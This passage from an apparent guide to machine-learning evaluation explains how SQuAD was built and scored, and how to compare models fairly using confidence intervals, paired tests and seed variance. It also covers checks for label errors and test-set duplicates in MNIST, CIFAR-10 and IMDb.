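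Such tests often depart from the standard benchmark. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) tested twelve language models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews drawn at random from the test set. The researchers ran each model twice at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. A score from such a test depends on the prompt, the temperature and the sample of reviews as well as the model. It isn't directly comparable with the 95.79% scored by a RoBERTa model trained on 20,000 IMDb reviews.

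### How crowdworkers wrote SQuAD

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD as a reading test large enough to train neural networks on, with questions written by people. They took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles ranked highest by PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it, and drew 536 of them at random. They split these articles into paragraphs and discarded any shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs on topics from pop stars to abstract concepts.

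They then hired workers in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers had to have completed at least 1,000 tasks, with 97% of their work accepted. They were paid $9 an hour and advised to spend four minutes on each paragraph. For each paragraph, a worker wrote up to five questions and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. The instructions encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph.

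Because every answer is a piece of the passage, a program can check it. This rule also excludes "why" questions whose answers the reader must put together from several places. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions by hand and found that 13.6% required combining sentences, if only to work out what a pronoun referred to. Most answers are short. About a third are names, another third are common noun phrases such as "property damage", and a fifth are dates and other numbers.

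People who understand a passage equally well may highlight slightly different words, so the researchers collected at least two more answers to each development and test question. The additional workers saw the paragraph and questions, and marked the shortest answer they could find, or none. For 2.6% of these questions, at least one additional worker found no answer. Each training question has only its original answer.

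The researchers split the data by article, so no article supplies both training and test questions. The development set has 10,570 questions on only 48 articles, an average of about 220 per article, so it covers few topics for its size. Stanford's online viewer lists the articles, which include Nikola Tesla, Super Bowl 50, prime numbers and the Black Death.

SQuAD is the only one of the four datasets with a secret test set. Stanford publishes the training and development sets, but builders who want an official score must submit their model for the organisers to run. This prevents builders from reading the test questions or training on them.

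A builder who wants to report a score on the public development set can hold out some training articles to choose settings. Scores on the held-out articles will probably be lower, because each training question has only one reference answer and a model's answer has fewer chances to match.

### Unanswerable questions in version 2.0

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage, so a model can choose the words that seem most related to the question without checking whether the passage supports them. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the passages don't answer and called the result SQuAD 2.0.

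Crowdworkers again wrote the questions, this time at $10.50 an hour and seven minutes per paragraph. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible but wrong answer. The workers also saw the original questions, which encouraged them to write in a similar style. One paragraph about conservation law mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and an unnamed 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of certain whales. A worker asked for the treaty's name, and a careless reader might well answer with the 1940 act.

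When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible one that the worker had planted. Questions that a computer program had made unanswerable, for example by swapping a name or a number, were much easier to detect.

| | SQuAD 1.1 questions | SQuAD 1.1 articles | SQuAD 2.0 questions | Of which unanswerable | SQuAD 2.0 articles |
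|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 87,599 | 442 | 130,319 | 43,498 | 442 |
| Development | 10,570 | 48 | 11,873 | 5,945 | 35 |
| Test | 9,533 | 46 | 8,862 | 4,332 | 28 |

Version 2.0 splits the articles in the same way, but its development and test sets leave out articles for which the researchers collected no unanswerable questions. About half of the questions in those two sets have no answer, compared with a third in the training set. A model that learns from the training set how often to abstain will therefore abstain too rarely on the test set.

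On an unanswerable question, a model gets full marks for abstaining and zero for any answer. A program that never answers scores 48.9 on the version 2.0 test set, because 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable. A score of 60 is therefore poor on version 2.0, though on version 1.1 it would mean the model had found a good share of the answers.

Many models produce an answer and an estimate of the probability that no answer exists, and abstain when that probability passes a threshold. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang set the threshold on the development set and applied it to the test set. The *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* can find the threshold that gives the highest score on the data it is scoring, and report that score as "best_exact" or "best_f1". These scores overestimate performance on new questions, because the script uses the correct answers to find the threshold.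 The script also reports separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, which are more informative than the total.

### Exact match and F1

Before comparing two answers, the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* simplifies both in the same four steps:

1. Change capitals to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce any run of spaces to one space.

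Exact match, or EM, is 1 if the two simplified strings are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 compares the words and ignores their order. Let p be the list of words in the model's answer, g the list in the reference answer, and m the number of words they share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it appears in both. Then

$$P = \frac{m}{|p|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|g|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|p|+|g|}$$

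Precision, P, is the share of words in the model's answer that are in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of words in the reference that are in the model's answer. If no words match, F1 is 0.

Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and a model answers "the movement of the monsoon trough". After simplification the answer is "movement of monsoon trough", which still differs from the reference, so EM is 0. Two of the answer's four words are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. Both reference words are in the answer, so recall is 2/2. F1 is then 4/6, or 0.67.

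Suppose the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity". The answer "Precipitation falls because of gravity" is right, but its EM is 0. Its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1/1, and its F1 is 2/6, or 0.33.

Most development and test questions have several reference answers. The script compares the model's answer with each of them and keeps the best result. For a set of N questions, where question i has the reference answers G_i and the model answers p_i, the final scores are

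$$\text{EM} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{g \in G_i} \text{EM}(p_i, g), \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{g \in G_i} F_1(p_i, g)$$

The first example would get full marks on both metrics if a second worker had highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough". Skipped questions still count, as in the 1987 speech tests. In version 1.1, each one scores 0 and is included in N.

These rules have some odd effects, as a few more examples illustrate.

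| Reference answer | Model's answer | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Einstein | 0 | 0.67 |
| 19 October 1512 | 19 October 1521 | 0 | 0.67 |
| second-largest | second largest | 0 | 0 |
| 93.5 | 935 | 1 | 1 |

A surname alone is a good answer in most contexts, but exact match rejects it when the reference answer is the full name. Stanford uses this case in a student handout to show how strict exact match is. A date with the wrong year gets the same F1 as the surname, because two of its three words still match. The scorer also deletes punctuation, so "second-largest" becomes a single word that matches neither word in "second largest", and 93.5 becomes identical to 935. Such cases are too rare to affect comparisons between weak systems, but they matter more when the best models differ by a few tenths of a point.

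### Scoring answers in full sentences

Exact match (EM) suited the models of 2016 to 2021, which could only select a piece of the passage, but chatbots write their own answers, usually in sentences. A correct 20-word reply to a question whose reference answer is one word has an EM of 0 and an F1 of about 0.1. For unanswerable questions, the SQuAD 2.0 script accepts only an empty answer, so a chatbot that correctly replies that the passage doesn't contain the answer scores 0 unless the researchers convert such replies to blanks.

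Researchers can reduce the problem by telling the model to copy the shortest possible answer from the passage. The score then depends partly on how well the model follows that instruction. A common alternative is to have a second language model judge whether the answer means the same as the reference.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, measured how well exact match, F1 and language-model judges agree with people. They had eight language models reason through and answer questions from four datasets similar to SQuAD, then labelled 1,288 of the answers correct or incorrect by hand. Exact match had a correlation of 0.22 with the human labels and F1 had 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85.

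When a model gives wordy answers, its exact match (EM) score can be far lower than the percentage of its answers that judges mark correct. On the HotpotQA dataset, one Mistral model had an EM of 7.1, while three judges marked between 84.6% and 89.0% of its answers correct. Ho and colleagues did not measure this gap on SQuAD, which they left out because they wanted datasets that models had not yet solved.

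Word matching works better for ranking whole systems than for marking single answers. *CUS-QA* (2025) tested models on questions about local knowledge, where many answers are names. Systems' average scores on several text-overlap metrics had correlations above 0.85 with human judgement. For a model judge, the correlation was above 0.95 in most conditions, but only about 0.6 to 0.8 on individual answers. The judge also tended to make mistakes on the same questions for every model it marked, so adding more models to the comparison will not remove those errors.

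Some judges are also more reliable than others. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 language models with human graders and found that 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or more consistently. Ho and colleagues found that judges were reliable on numbers but less so on job titles, and did not favour answers written by the same model. A paper that uses a judge should name the exact model and prompt, and check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

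Some researchers keep F1 but replace the word matching. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, uses a judge to decide whether each item is correct, then calculates precision and recall from those decisions. The judge agreed with human markers on 92.8% of 3,313 items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model, and the resulting F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965 with those from human marking.

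For SQuAD, a sensible compromise is to run exact match (EM) first and send only the failures to a judge, as Ho and colleagues also recommend. This saves computing and keeps the official EM available for comparison with older results. The combined score can't be lower than EM, so the difference between it and an official EM score shouldn't be treated as progress.

### Scores on SQuAD since 2016

The first SQuAD paper included a simple baseline that chose the text whose surroundings shared the most words with the question, which had an F1 of about 20 on the test set. The researchers' own model, a logistic regression with 180 million features of the words and grammar, reached an F1 of 51.0 and an EM of 40.4. It picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so its main difficulty was finding where the answer began and ended. Within a few months, a neural network by Shuohang Wang and Jing Jiang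 reached an F1 of 70.3.

The table follows the scores from there, on the hidden test sets. An ensemble is a combination of several models.

| Date | System | Version | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | QANet (ensemble) | 1.1 | 83.9 | 89.7 |
| October 2018 | BERT (ensemble) | 1.1 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| May 2019 | XLNet | 1.1 | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| July 2021 | ANNA | 1.1 | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| May 2018 | DocQA with ELMo | 2.0 | 63.4 | 66.3 |
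| November 2018 | BERT | 2.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| September 2019 | ALBERT (ensemble) | 2.0 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble) | 2.0 | 90.9 | 93.2 |

Much of the rise came from pretraining. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words in a large amount of ordinary text before training it on SQuAD questions. In May 2018 the best system on version 2.0 scored only 17 F1 points above a program that always abstains. Six months later a single BERT model had doubled that lead. By 2019 the leading systems on both versions had passed the human scores on Stanford's leaderboard, and progress then slowed to tenths of a point.

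The leaderboard's top entries have not changed since the summer of 2021. Its newest entries date from September 2023, and Ecosyste.ms' *Visually Explore the Stanford Question Answering Dataset* records the last change to the site's code in October 2023. None of the leading entries is a current commercial chatbot. The submission rule is probably one reason, since companies that sell access to a model rarely hand over the model itself. Recent results therefore come mostly from the public questions, with prompts and samples that vary between studies.

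In November 2026, *SAGE-QA* tested eight configurations of language models on the same 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. Gemini's EM was 1.45 points higher than Claude's. Gemini matched the reference on 283 more of the answerable questions but wrongly answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones, for a net lead of 145 questions. The two models wrongly abstained about equally often. Most of Claude's deficit on answerable questions came from answers that failed the word matching, so the ranking depends heavily on how the two models phrase their answers. Someone who needs a system that abstains when a document lacks the answer might reasonably prefer Claude, despite its lower score.

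Models that anyone can download differed more in how often they abstained. Without special training, three of them answered between 29% and 51% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 8.5% to 11.3% for Claude and Gemini. Training them on the task raised their EM by 21 to 34 points. After training, two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, matched the reference on almost the same number of answerable questions. The larger model scored about 3.3 points higher because it correctly abstained on 327 more unanswerable questions.

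## Deciding whether one model beats another

If one network classifies 95.0% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly and another classifies 95.3%, the second may be better, or it may have scored higher only because of which 10,000 images are in the test set. The first step in deciding between these explanations is to work out how much a single score could vary by chance.

### The margin of error on one score

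Each test example is either right or wrong, so the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. If ν is the measured error rate, a single example has a variance of ν(1 − ν), and averaging over n independent examples divides this by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the test error and the population error. The ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction:

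$$\nu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\nu(1-\nu)}{n}}$$

If someone drew many new test sets of the same size and calculated this interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population error.

| Benchmark | Score | Test examples | Errors | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 10,000 | 30 | ±0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 10,000 | 500 | ±0.43 |
| IMDb | 95% | 25,000 | 1,250 | ±0.27 |
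| SQuAD 1.1 | 90% EM | 9,533 | 953 | ±0.60 |

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many examples. The formula is least reliable when errors are rare. For the MNIST record of nine errors, it gives a range of about 3 to 15 errors per 10,000 images, while an exact calculation gives about 4 to 17.

F1 needs a different formula because a single answer can score anything from 0 to 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the variance of the individual scores directly and dividing it by n. The coin-toss formula tends to give intervals that are too wide for F1, and Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used it anyway.

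### Questions about the same article

SQuAD's true interval is wider than ±0.6, because its 9,533 test questions come from only 46 articles, an average of about 207 per article. A model that handles one article's vocabulary poorly may get many of that article's questions wrong. A new test set would have different articles, so the score varies by chance with the choice of articles as well as the choice of questions.

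The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which groups the questions by article. If s with subscript i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum is how many more or fewer marks the model got on article c than expected from the model's average. The result is close to the ordinary standard error if scores within an article are unrelated, and larger if they tend to rise and fall together.

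With 207 questions per article, even a weak correlation between scores on the same article matters. If every group has m scores and any two scores in a group have a correlation of ρ, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.01 would widen SQuAD's interval from ±0.6 to about ±1.05.

Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. SQuAD's factor is unknown because outsiders can't see the test answers, but a factor like DROP's would make the interval about ±1.8. Builders can calculate a clustered interval on the public development set, though the estimate will be rough because the set has only 48 articles.

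Some indirect evidence suggests that the ordinary interval is too narrow. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues followed SQuAD's procedure to make a new test set from 48 other Wikipedia articles. Their ordinary intervals averaged ±0.6 F1, but models' scores on the old and new sets differed by 1.5 F1 on average. The change of articles may explain much of this difference, although different crowdworkers also wrote the new questions.

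The same correction applies to IMDb, where one film can have up to 30 reviews, and to MNIST, where each person wrote many digits. The groups in both datasets are much smaller, so the effect is probably smaller too.

### Counting only the disagreements

Comparing two models' confidence intervals is a poor way to decide which model is better. Both models are scored on the same images, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores but affects the difference between them much less. Yadav and Bottou therefore use a paired comparison, which ignores every example that both models got right or both got wrong.

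Let n₁₂ be the number of examples that only the first model got wrong, and n₂₁ the number that only the second got wrong. Shared errors cancel, so the difference between the error rates is

$$\nu_1 - \nu_2 = \frac{n_{12} - n_{21}}{n}$$

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a toss of a fair coin. With D = n₁₂ + n₂₁ disagreements, the difference n₁₂ − n₂₁ then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √D. The first model is significantly worse if

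$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ge z\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

where z is about 1.64 for a one-sided 95% test. A one-sided test is appropriate only if the researchers said beforehand which model they expected to win. Otherwise z should be 1.96. Statisticians know this method as McNemar's test.

Suppose one model makes 30 errors on MNIST and another makes 20. Their separate intervals, 0.30% ± 0.11 and 0.20% ± 0.09, overlap. Whether the difference is significant depends on how many errors the two models share.

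| | 15 shared errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first model wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Only the second model wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Difference | 10 | 10 |
| Difference needed (1.64 × √D) | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| Chance of so large a lead if the models are equal | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Significant at the one-sided 95% level? | Yes | No |

Yadav and Bottou note that four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to show that one model is worse than another. This holds only if the better model gets right every example the other gets right, and even then the evidence is borderline. If the models were equally good, each of the four examples they disagree on would be like a fair coin toss, and all four would favor a given model one time in 16, or 6.25%. An exact test at the 5% level would therefore require five.

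Readers can't tell from published accuracies how many errors two models share, which is a good reason for researchers to publish each model's answer to every test example. Without those answers, a reader can assume the worst case, in which the models share no errors and D is the sum of their errors. If one CIFAR-10 model makes 500 errors, another would need to make at least 51 fewer, a lead of about half a percentage point, to be significantly better however many errors they share.

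F1 scores can be compared the same way, by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of the differences. For SQuAD, the clustered formula uses these differences in place of the scores.

A test set can also be too small to reveal a real improvement. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison will detect 80% of the time, using a two-sided 95% test. When every answer is right or wrong, it is approximately

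$$\delta = 2.8\,\frac{\sqrt{D}}{n}$$

If two CIFAR-10 models disagree in this way on 400 images, δ is 0.56 percentage points. An experiment on those models will probably fail to confirm a gain of 0.1 points, even if the gain is real.

### Many comparisons on the same test set

A significance test at the 95% confidence level gives a false winner in about 5% of comparisons between equally good models. Someone who tries 20 useless changes to a network can therefore expect about one to look like an improvement.

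The simplest way to account for making many comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of comparisons, K. With 50 comparisons, each one is tested at the 0.1% level instead of 5%. K should include the variants that the researchers tried and dropped as well as those in the final paper.

Yadav and Bottou work through a case with 10,000 test examples, on which the first model makes 200 errors and the second makes 170. Only the first is wrong on 40 examples, and only the second is wrong on 10. The difference of 30 is 4.2 times √50, where 50 is the number of examples that exactly one model gets wrong. If each model were equally likely to be the wrong one on those examples, a difference at least this large in the second model's favor would occur about once in 90,000 tries. The conclusion that the first model is worse therefore holds at the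 95% level even when it is one of 4,545 comparisons.

As a test set is reused, estimates of each model's error rate become uncertain much sooner than the comparison between models does. For a single measurement, the interval for the first model's error rate is 2% ± 0.27 percentage points, which just excludes the second model's 1.7%. After a correction for 50 experiments, the interval widens to 2% ± 0.5 percentage points, which includes 1.7%. A heavily reused test set can therefore still show which model is better when it no longer gives a precise error rate for either one.

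The correction strictly applies only if the researchers fix all K comparisons in advance. In practice, they look at one result before deciding what to try next. Experiments with new test data can check whether this has inflated the scores on these four benchmarks.

### Luck in training

The paired test compares two trained models, but a claim about a method also has to account for chance differences between training runs. Those differences depend on the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator.

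Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each, and with 500 more for a minute each. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, ran a more accurate method 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the training images per run.

| Experiment | Runs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Gap between best and worst |
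|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 points | 1.82 points |
| Picard, longer training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 points | 1.27 points |
| Jordan, 64 passes | 60,000 | 94.42% | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

Jordan tested Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others by splitting the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracy on the whole population of such images varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points. So for fully trained networks like these, a lucky seed mostly raises accuracy on the particular test images and has little effect on accuracy on new ones.

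A limited number of borderline images produce most of the variation between runs, and each run's result on one of them is almost independent of its result on the others. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of runs got one such image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

Repeated runs of the same method sometimes do differ in quality. This was true of networks that Jordan trained for only four passes over the data, and of copies of BERT-Large trained further on a small set of sentence pairs. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 2.08 points for BERT-Large, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Running an unstable method several times and keeping the model that does best on a validation set can produce a better model, but the extra runs then count as part of the computation the method requires.

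Reporting only the best run is misleading. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 0.23 points above the mean, so a method run ten times can seem to beat an identical method run once. Researchers can do this without meaning to. Picard points out that every small change to a network has the same effect as trying another random seed, and that reviewers then favour the papers with the highest scores. Picard recommends reporting the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum.

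Confirming a small gain takes many runs. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, calculates that confirming a gain of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs if the standard deviation is 0.14 and the older method's average is already known. Those runs would take 11.1 hours with a standard five-minute training method and 7.3 minutes with Jordan's fast one.

Researchers often use three runs, which is very few. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) compared small changes to training methods using three seeds each. An ordinary test that ignored the pairing by seed sometimes gave p-values below 0.01, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the methods are equally good. A paired permutation test gave about 0.24 throughout, but this isn't very informative, because with three pairs the test can't give a p-value much below 0.25, however large the gain.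 It swaps the labels "old" and "new" within each pair, and three pairs allow only eight arrangements, two of which are always at least as extreme as the real one. With six pairs, the p-value can reach 0.03.

Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but not in the choice of test examples. To account for the choice of examples, researchers can calculate the share of each method's runs that got each example right, take the difference between the two methods' shares on each example, and compute the standard error of these differences, called the paired standard error.

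A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so chance also affects comparisons in this way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation usually added more noise to comparisons than the choice of questions did, so averaging several answers per question can greatly reduce the noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because that changes the model's behaviour.

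### Uneven tuning

A significance test can't correct for tuning one method more than the other. If researchers try 100 settings for their own method and use the default settings for an older one, the new method may win on every seed and every test set only because its settings are better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that such a comparison measures tuning effort as much as the quality of the method. A fair comparison requires comparable tuning for both methods, though their final settings can differ.

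Unequal comparisons have misled research areas. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning. In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together, most of the apparent progress came from better underlying networks and larger tuning budgets. When researchers held these equal, the best methods differed only marginally. In recommender systems, a carefully tuned version of an old method beat all the newer ones.

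Programs given the same time budget may still run for different lengths of time. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three programs that choose models and settings automatically. Two treated the time budget as a strict limit, while the researchers' own program only checked it inside its main loop. Researchers should therefore report how long each program ran. The flawed comparison produced extremely small p-values, but these were not evidence that it was fair.

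A comparison is also unfair when only some of the models were tuned on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) trained 36,000 model variants and found that such tuning inflated scores on every benchmark it covered. Rankings rarely changed when all the models had the same advantage. But a new method tuned properly, on validation data, is at a disadvantage against published scores from test-set tuning. The best solution is to retune the older method on the same validation set. A similar problem arises with chatbots when researchers test many prompts on a benchmark, keep the one that scores highest, and compare it with a default prompt on the same questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a case of the winner's curse, the tendency of a winning score to be partly luck.

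### Steps of a fair comparison

1. Before running anything, choose the metric, the number of comparisons and the smallest difference that would matter. Check that the test set is large enough to detect it.
2. Give both methods the same training data, including any pretraining data, unless the data are what the comparison is about.
3. Tune both on the same validation set, with the same number of trials or the same measured computing time.
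4. Fix the settings, then train each method with several new seeds. Decide the number of runs in advance and keep them all.
5. Run the finished models on the test set and save every answer. For SQuAD, use the development set if the official test returns only total scores, and keep it out of the tuning.
6. Calculate the average difference and its paired interval, grouping SQuAD questions by article, IMDb reviews by film and, where possible, MNIST digits by writer.
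7. Correct for the number of comparisons, including abandoned variants.
8. Report the interval, the number of disagreements in each direction, the spread between runs and the tuning budget for each method. Publish the saved answers so that later researchers can make paired comparisons with them.

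## Checking the test set for wrong labels, duplicates and leaked answers

The usual calculations for comparing models assume that the recorded answers are right and that the models were not trained on the test examples. Neither assumption is entirely true of these four datasets. An evaluator can check fairly easily for wrong labels and for copies of test examples in the training set. It is much harder to find out whether a language model was trained on web pages that contain the test questions.

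### How researchers searched for wrong labels

Paying people to recheck whole test sets would be expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). They applied it to ten datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDb but not SQuAD.

The algorithm, confident learning, starts from the probabilities that a model gives to each class. For each class j, it averages the model's probability for j over X_j, the examples labelled j:

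$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

An example counts as a probable member of another class if the model's probability for that class reaches a threshold. The threshold is the model's average probability for the class over examples with that label. If pictures labelled "dog" get an average dog probability of 0.85, a picture labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.9 counts as a probable dog. Each class has its own threshold because a model may give lower probabilities to some classes than others. The algorithm uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many examples, starting with those whose recorded label is least probable compared with the best alternative.

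A model may repeat the label of an example it has trained on. The researchers therefore trained each model on the training set, continued training it on part of the test set, and used its predicted probabilities only for the remaining part. They rotated the parts until every test example had a prediction.

Five crowdworkers then judged each flagged example independently. They saw the recorded label and the algorithm's suggestion in random order, and could choose either one, both or neither. The researchers counted an example as a label error if fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label.

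| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 10,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Flagged by the algorithm | 100 | 275 | 1,310 |
| Counted as label errors | 15 | 54 | 725 |
| Share of the test set | 0.15% | 0.54% | 2.90% |
| Errors where most workers chose the suggested label | 10 | 18 | 173 |
| Errors where most workers chose neither label | 3 | 4 | – |
| Errors with no majority | 2 | 32 | 552 |

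These counts are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag. For ImageNet, the researchers examined 1,000 unflagged images and found a problem with 16% of the labels, which raised their estimate from about 6% to about 20%. The gap is probably much smaller for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten fairly distinct classes instead of a thousand. Also, in more than half of the unflagged ImageNet images with a problem, two labels both fitted.

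A disputed label may still be correct. Workers spent about five seconds on each image, and they reached no majority on most of CIFAR-10's 54 label errors.

Northcutt and Athalye are affiliated with Cleanlab, which sells software for finding label errors, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such errors are common and important. They published the flagged examples and their code, which lets anyone check the counts.

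### What the disputed labels do to high scores

An accuracy of 99.87% on MNIST means 13 mistakes, fewer than the 15 disputed labels. The record is nine mistakes, and a model that makes only nine must have given the official answer on at least six of the 15 disputed images, including at least one of the ten for which most workers preferred another digit. Going from 13 mistakes to nine may therefore only mean that a model has become better at predicting doubtful labels. On CIFAR-10, the Vision Transformer also makes slightly fewer mistakes (about 50) than there are disputed labels (54).

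For IMDb, a "wrong" label usually means that readers disagree with the reviewer's own star rating. In 552 of the 725 cases, the workers reached no majority, which was possible only because they could also answer "both" or "neither". They clearly reversed the label in the other 173, or 0.7% of the test set. Those 173 labels are correct for a model meant to predict star ratings, but wrong for one meant to judge what the text expresses.

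A model that matched the workers' majority on every review would score between 97.1% and 99.3%, losing 0.7 points for the reversed labels and up to 2.2 more for the undecided ones. RoBERTa scored 95.79%, which is about 1,050 mistakes, too many for disputed labels alone to explain.

### Whether corrected labels change the ranking

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-10, and found that removing or correcting the label errors left the rankings largely unchanged. This is expected when so few labels are wrong. If two CIFAR-10 models differ by 100 mistakes, correcting 18 labels can't reverse their order.

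The ranking did change when they scored the models only on images whose labels the workers had clearly corrected. On CIFAR-10's 18 such images, the small network VGG-11 matched five of the original labels and 12 of the corrected ones, while the larger VGG-19 matched nine of the original labels and seven of the corrected ones. VGG-19 seems to have learned some of the labelling mistakes.

To estimate when this would matter, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled images in the test set. VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 on corrected labels once that share had risen by about five percentage points. The share in the actual CIFAR-10 test set is under 0.2%, far below that point. The CIFAR-10 result also depends on a difference of five images out of 18, which is weak evidence about small and large networks in general. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet,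 where the researchers had 1,428 corrected images.

An evaluator can download the corrected labels and report a second score beside the official one. For IMDb, this requires the index files that Northcutt and colleagues supply, because the reviews have no standard order and computers may read them in different orders. The evaluator should also say how the second score treats the undecided examples, which Northcutt and colleagues left out of theirs.

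Checking a model's mistakes by hand is also worthwhile, and takes only a few minutes when there are 30 of them on MNIST. But an evaluator who checks only the mistakes will find the wrong labels that lowered the model's score and miss those that raised it. A fairer check covers every example on which the compared models disagree, and hides the recorded label and the models' answers from the person judging.

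### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

Some near-duplicates that CIFAR-10's creators missed have one copy in the test set and another in the training set. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler trained a small network on the training set and used it to turn each picture into a list of numbers describing its visual features. For every test picture, they found the training picture with the most similar list. A person then checked the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

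They found 286 test pictures with a duplicate in the training set and another 39 with a duplicate inside the test set. Their headline figure of 3.3% includes both groups, so about 2.9% of test pictures have a copy in the training set. None of the copies was exact. Most were differently processed versions of the same photograph, and a few showed different but very similar scenes. Frogs, automobiles and airplanes had the most duplicates.

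A network that has memorized its training data can easily label these pictures correctly. ResNet-110, a standard network, had an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set but made no mistakes on the pictures with a copy in the training set.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images. They followed the original labelling instructions and compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data to avoid adding another duplicate. The resulting dataset, ciFAIR-10, differs from CIFAR-10 only in the replaced test images.

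| Network | Error rate on CIFAR-10 | Error rate on ciFAIR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% |
| DenseNet | 3.90% | 4.20% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.89% | 4.25% |
| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% |
| ResNeXt | 3.56% | 3.95% |

Across these five networks and a simpler sixth, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points. The 9% to 14% drop in the paper's abstract is relative to the original error rates and includes the related dataset CIFAR-100, where about 10% of the test pictures have duplicates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point at most. Only DenseNet and Wide ResNet changed places in the ranking, and they had been one mistake apart on the original test set.

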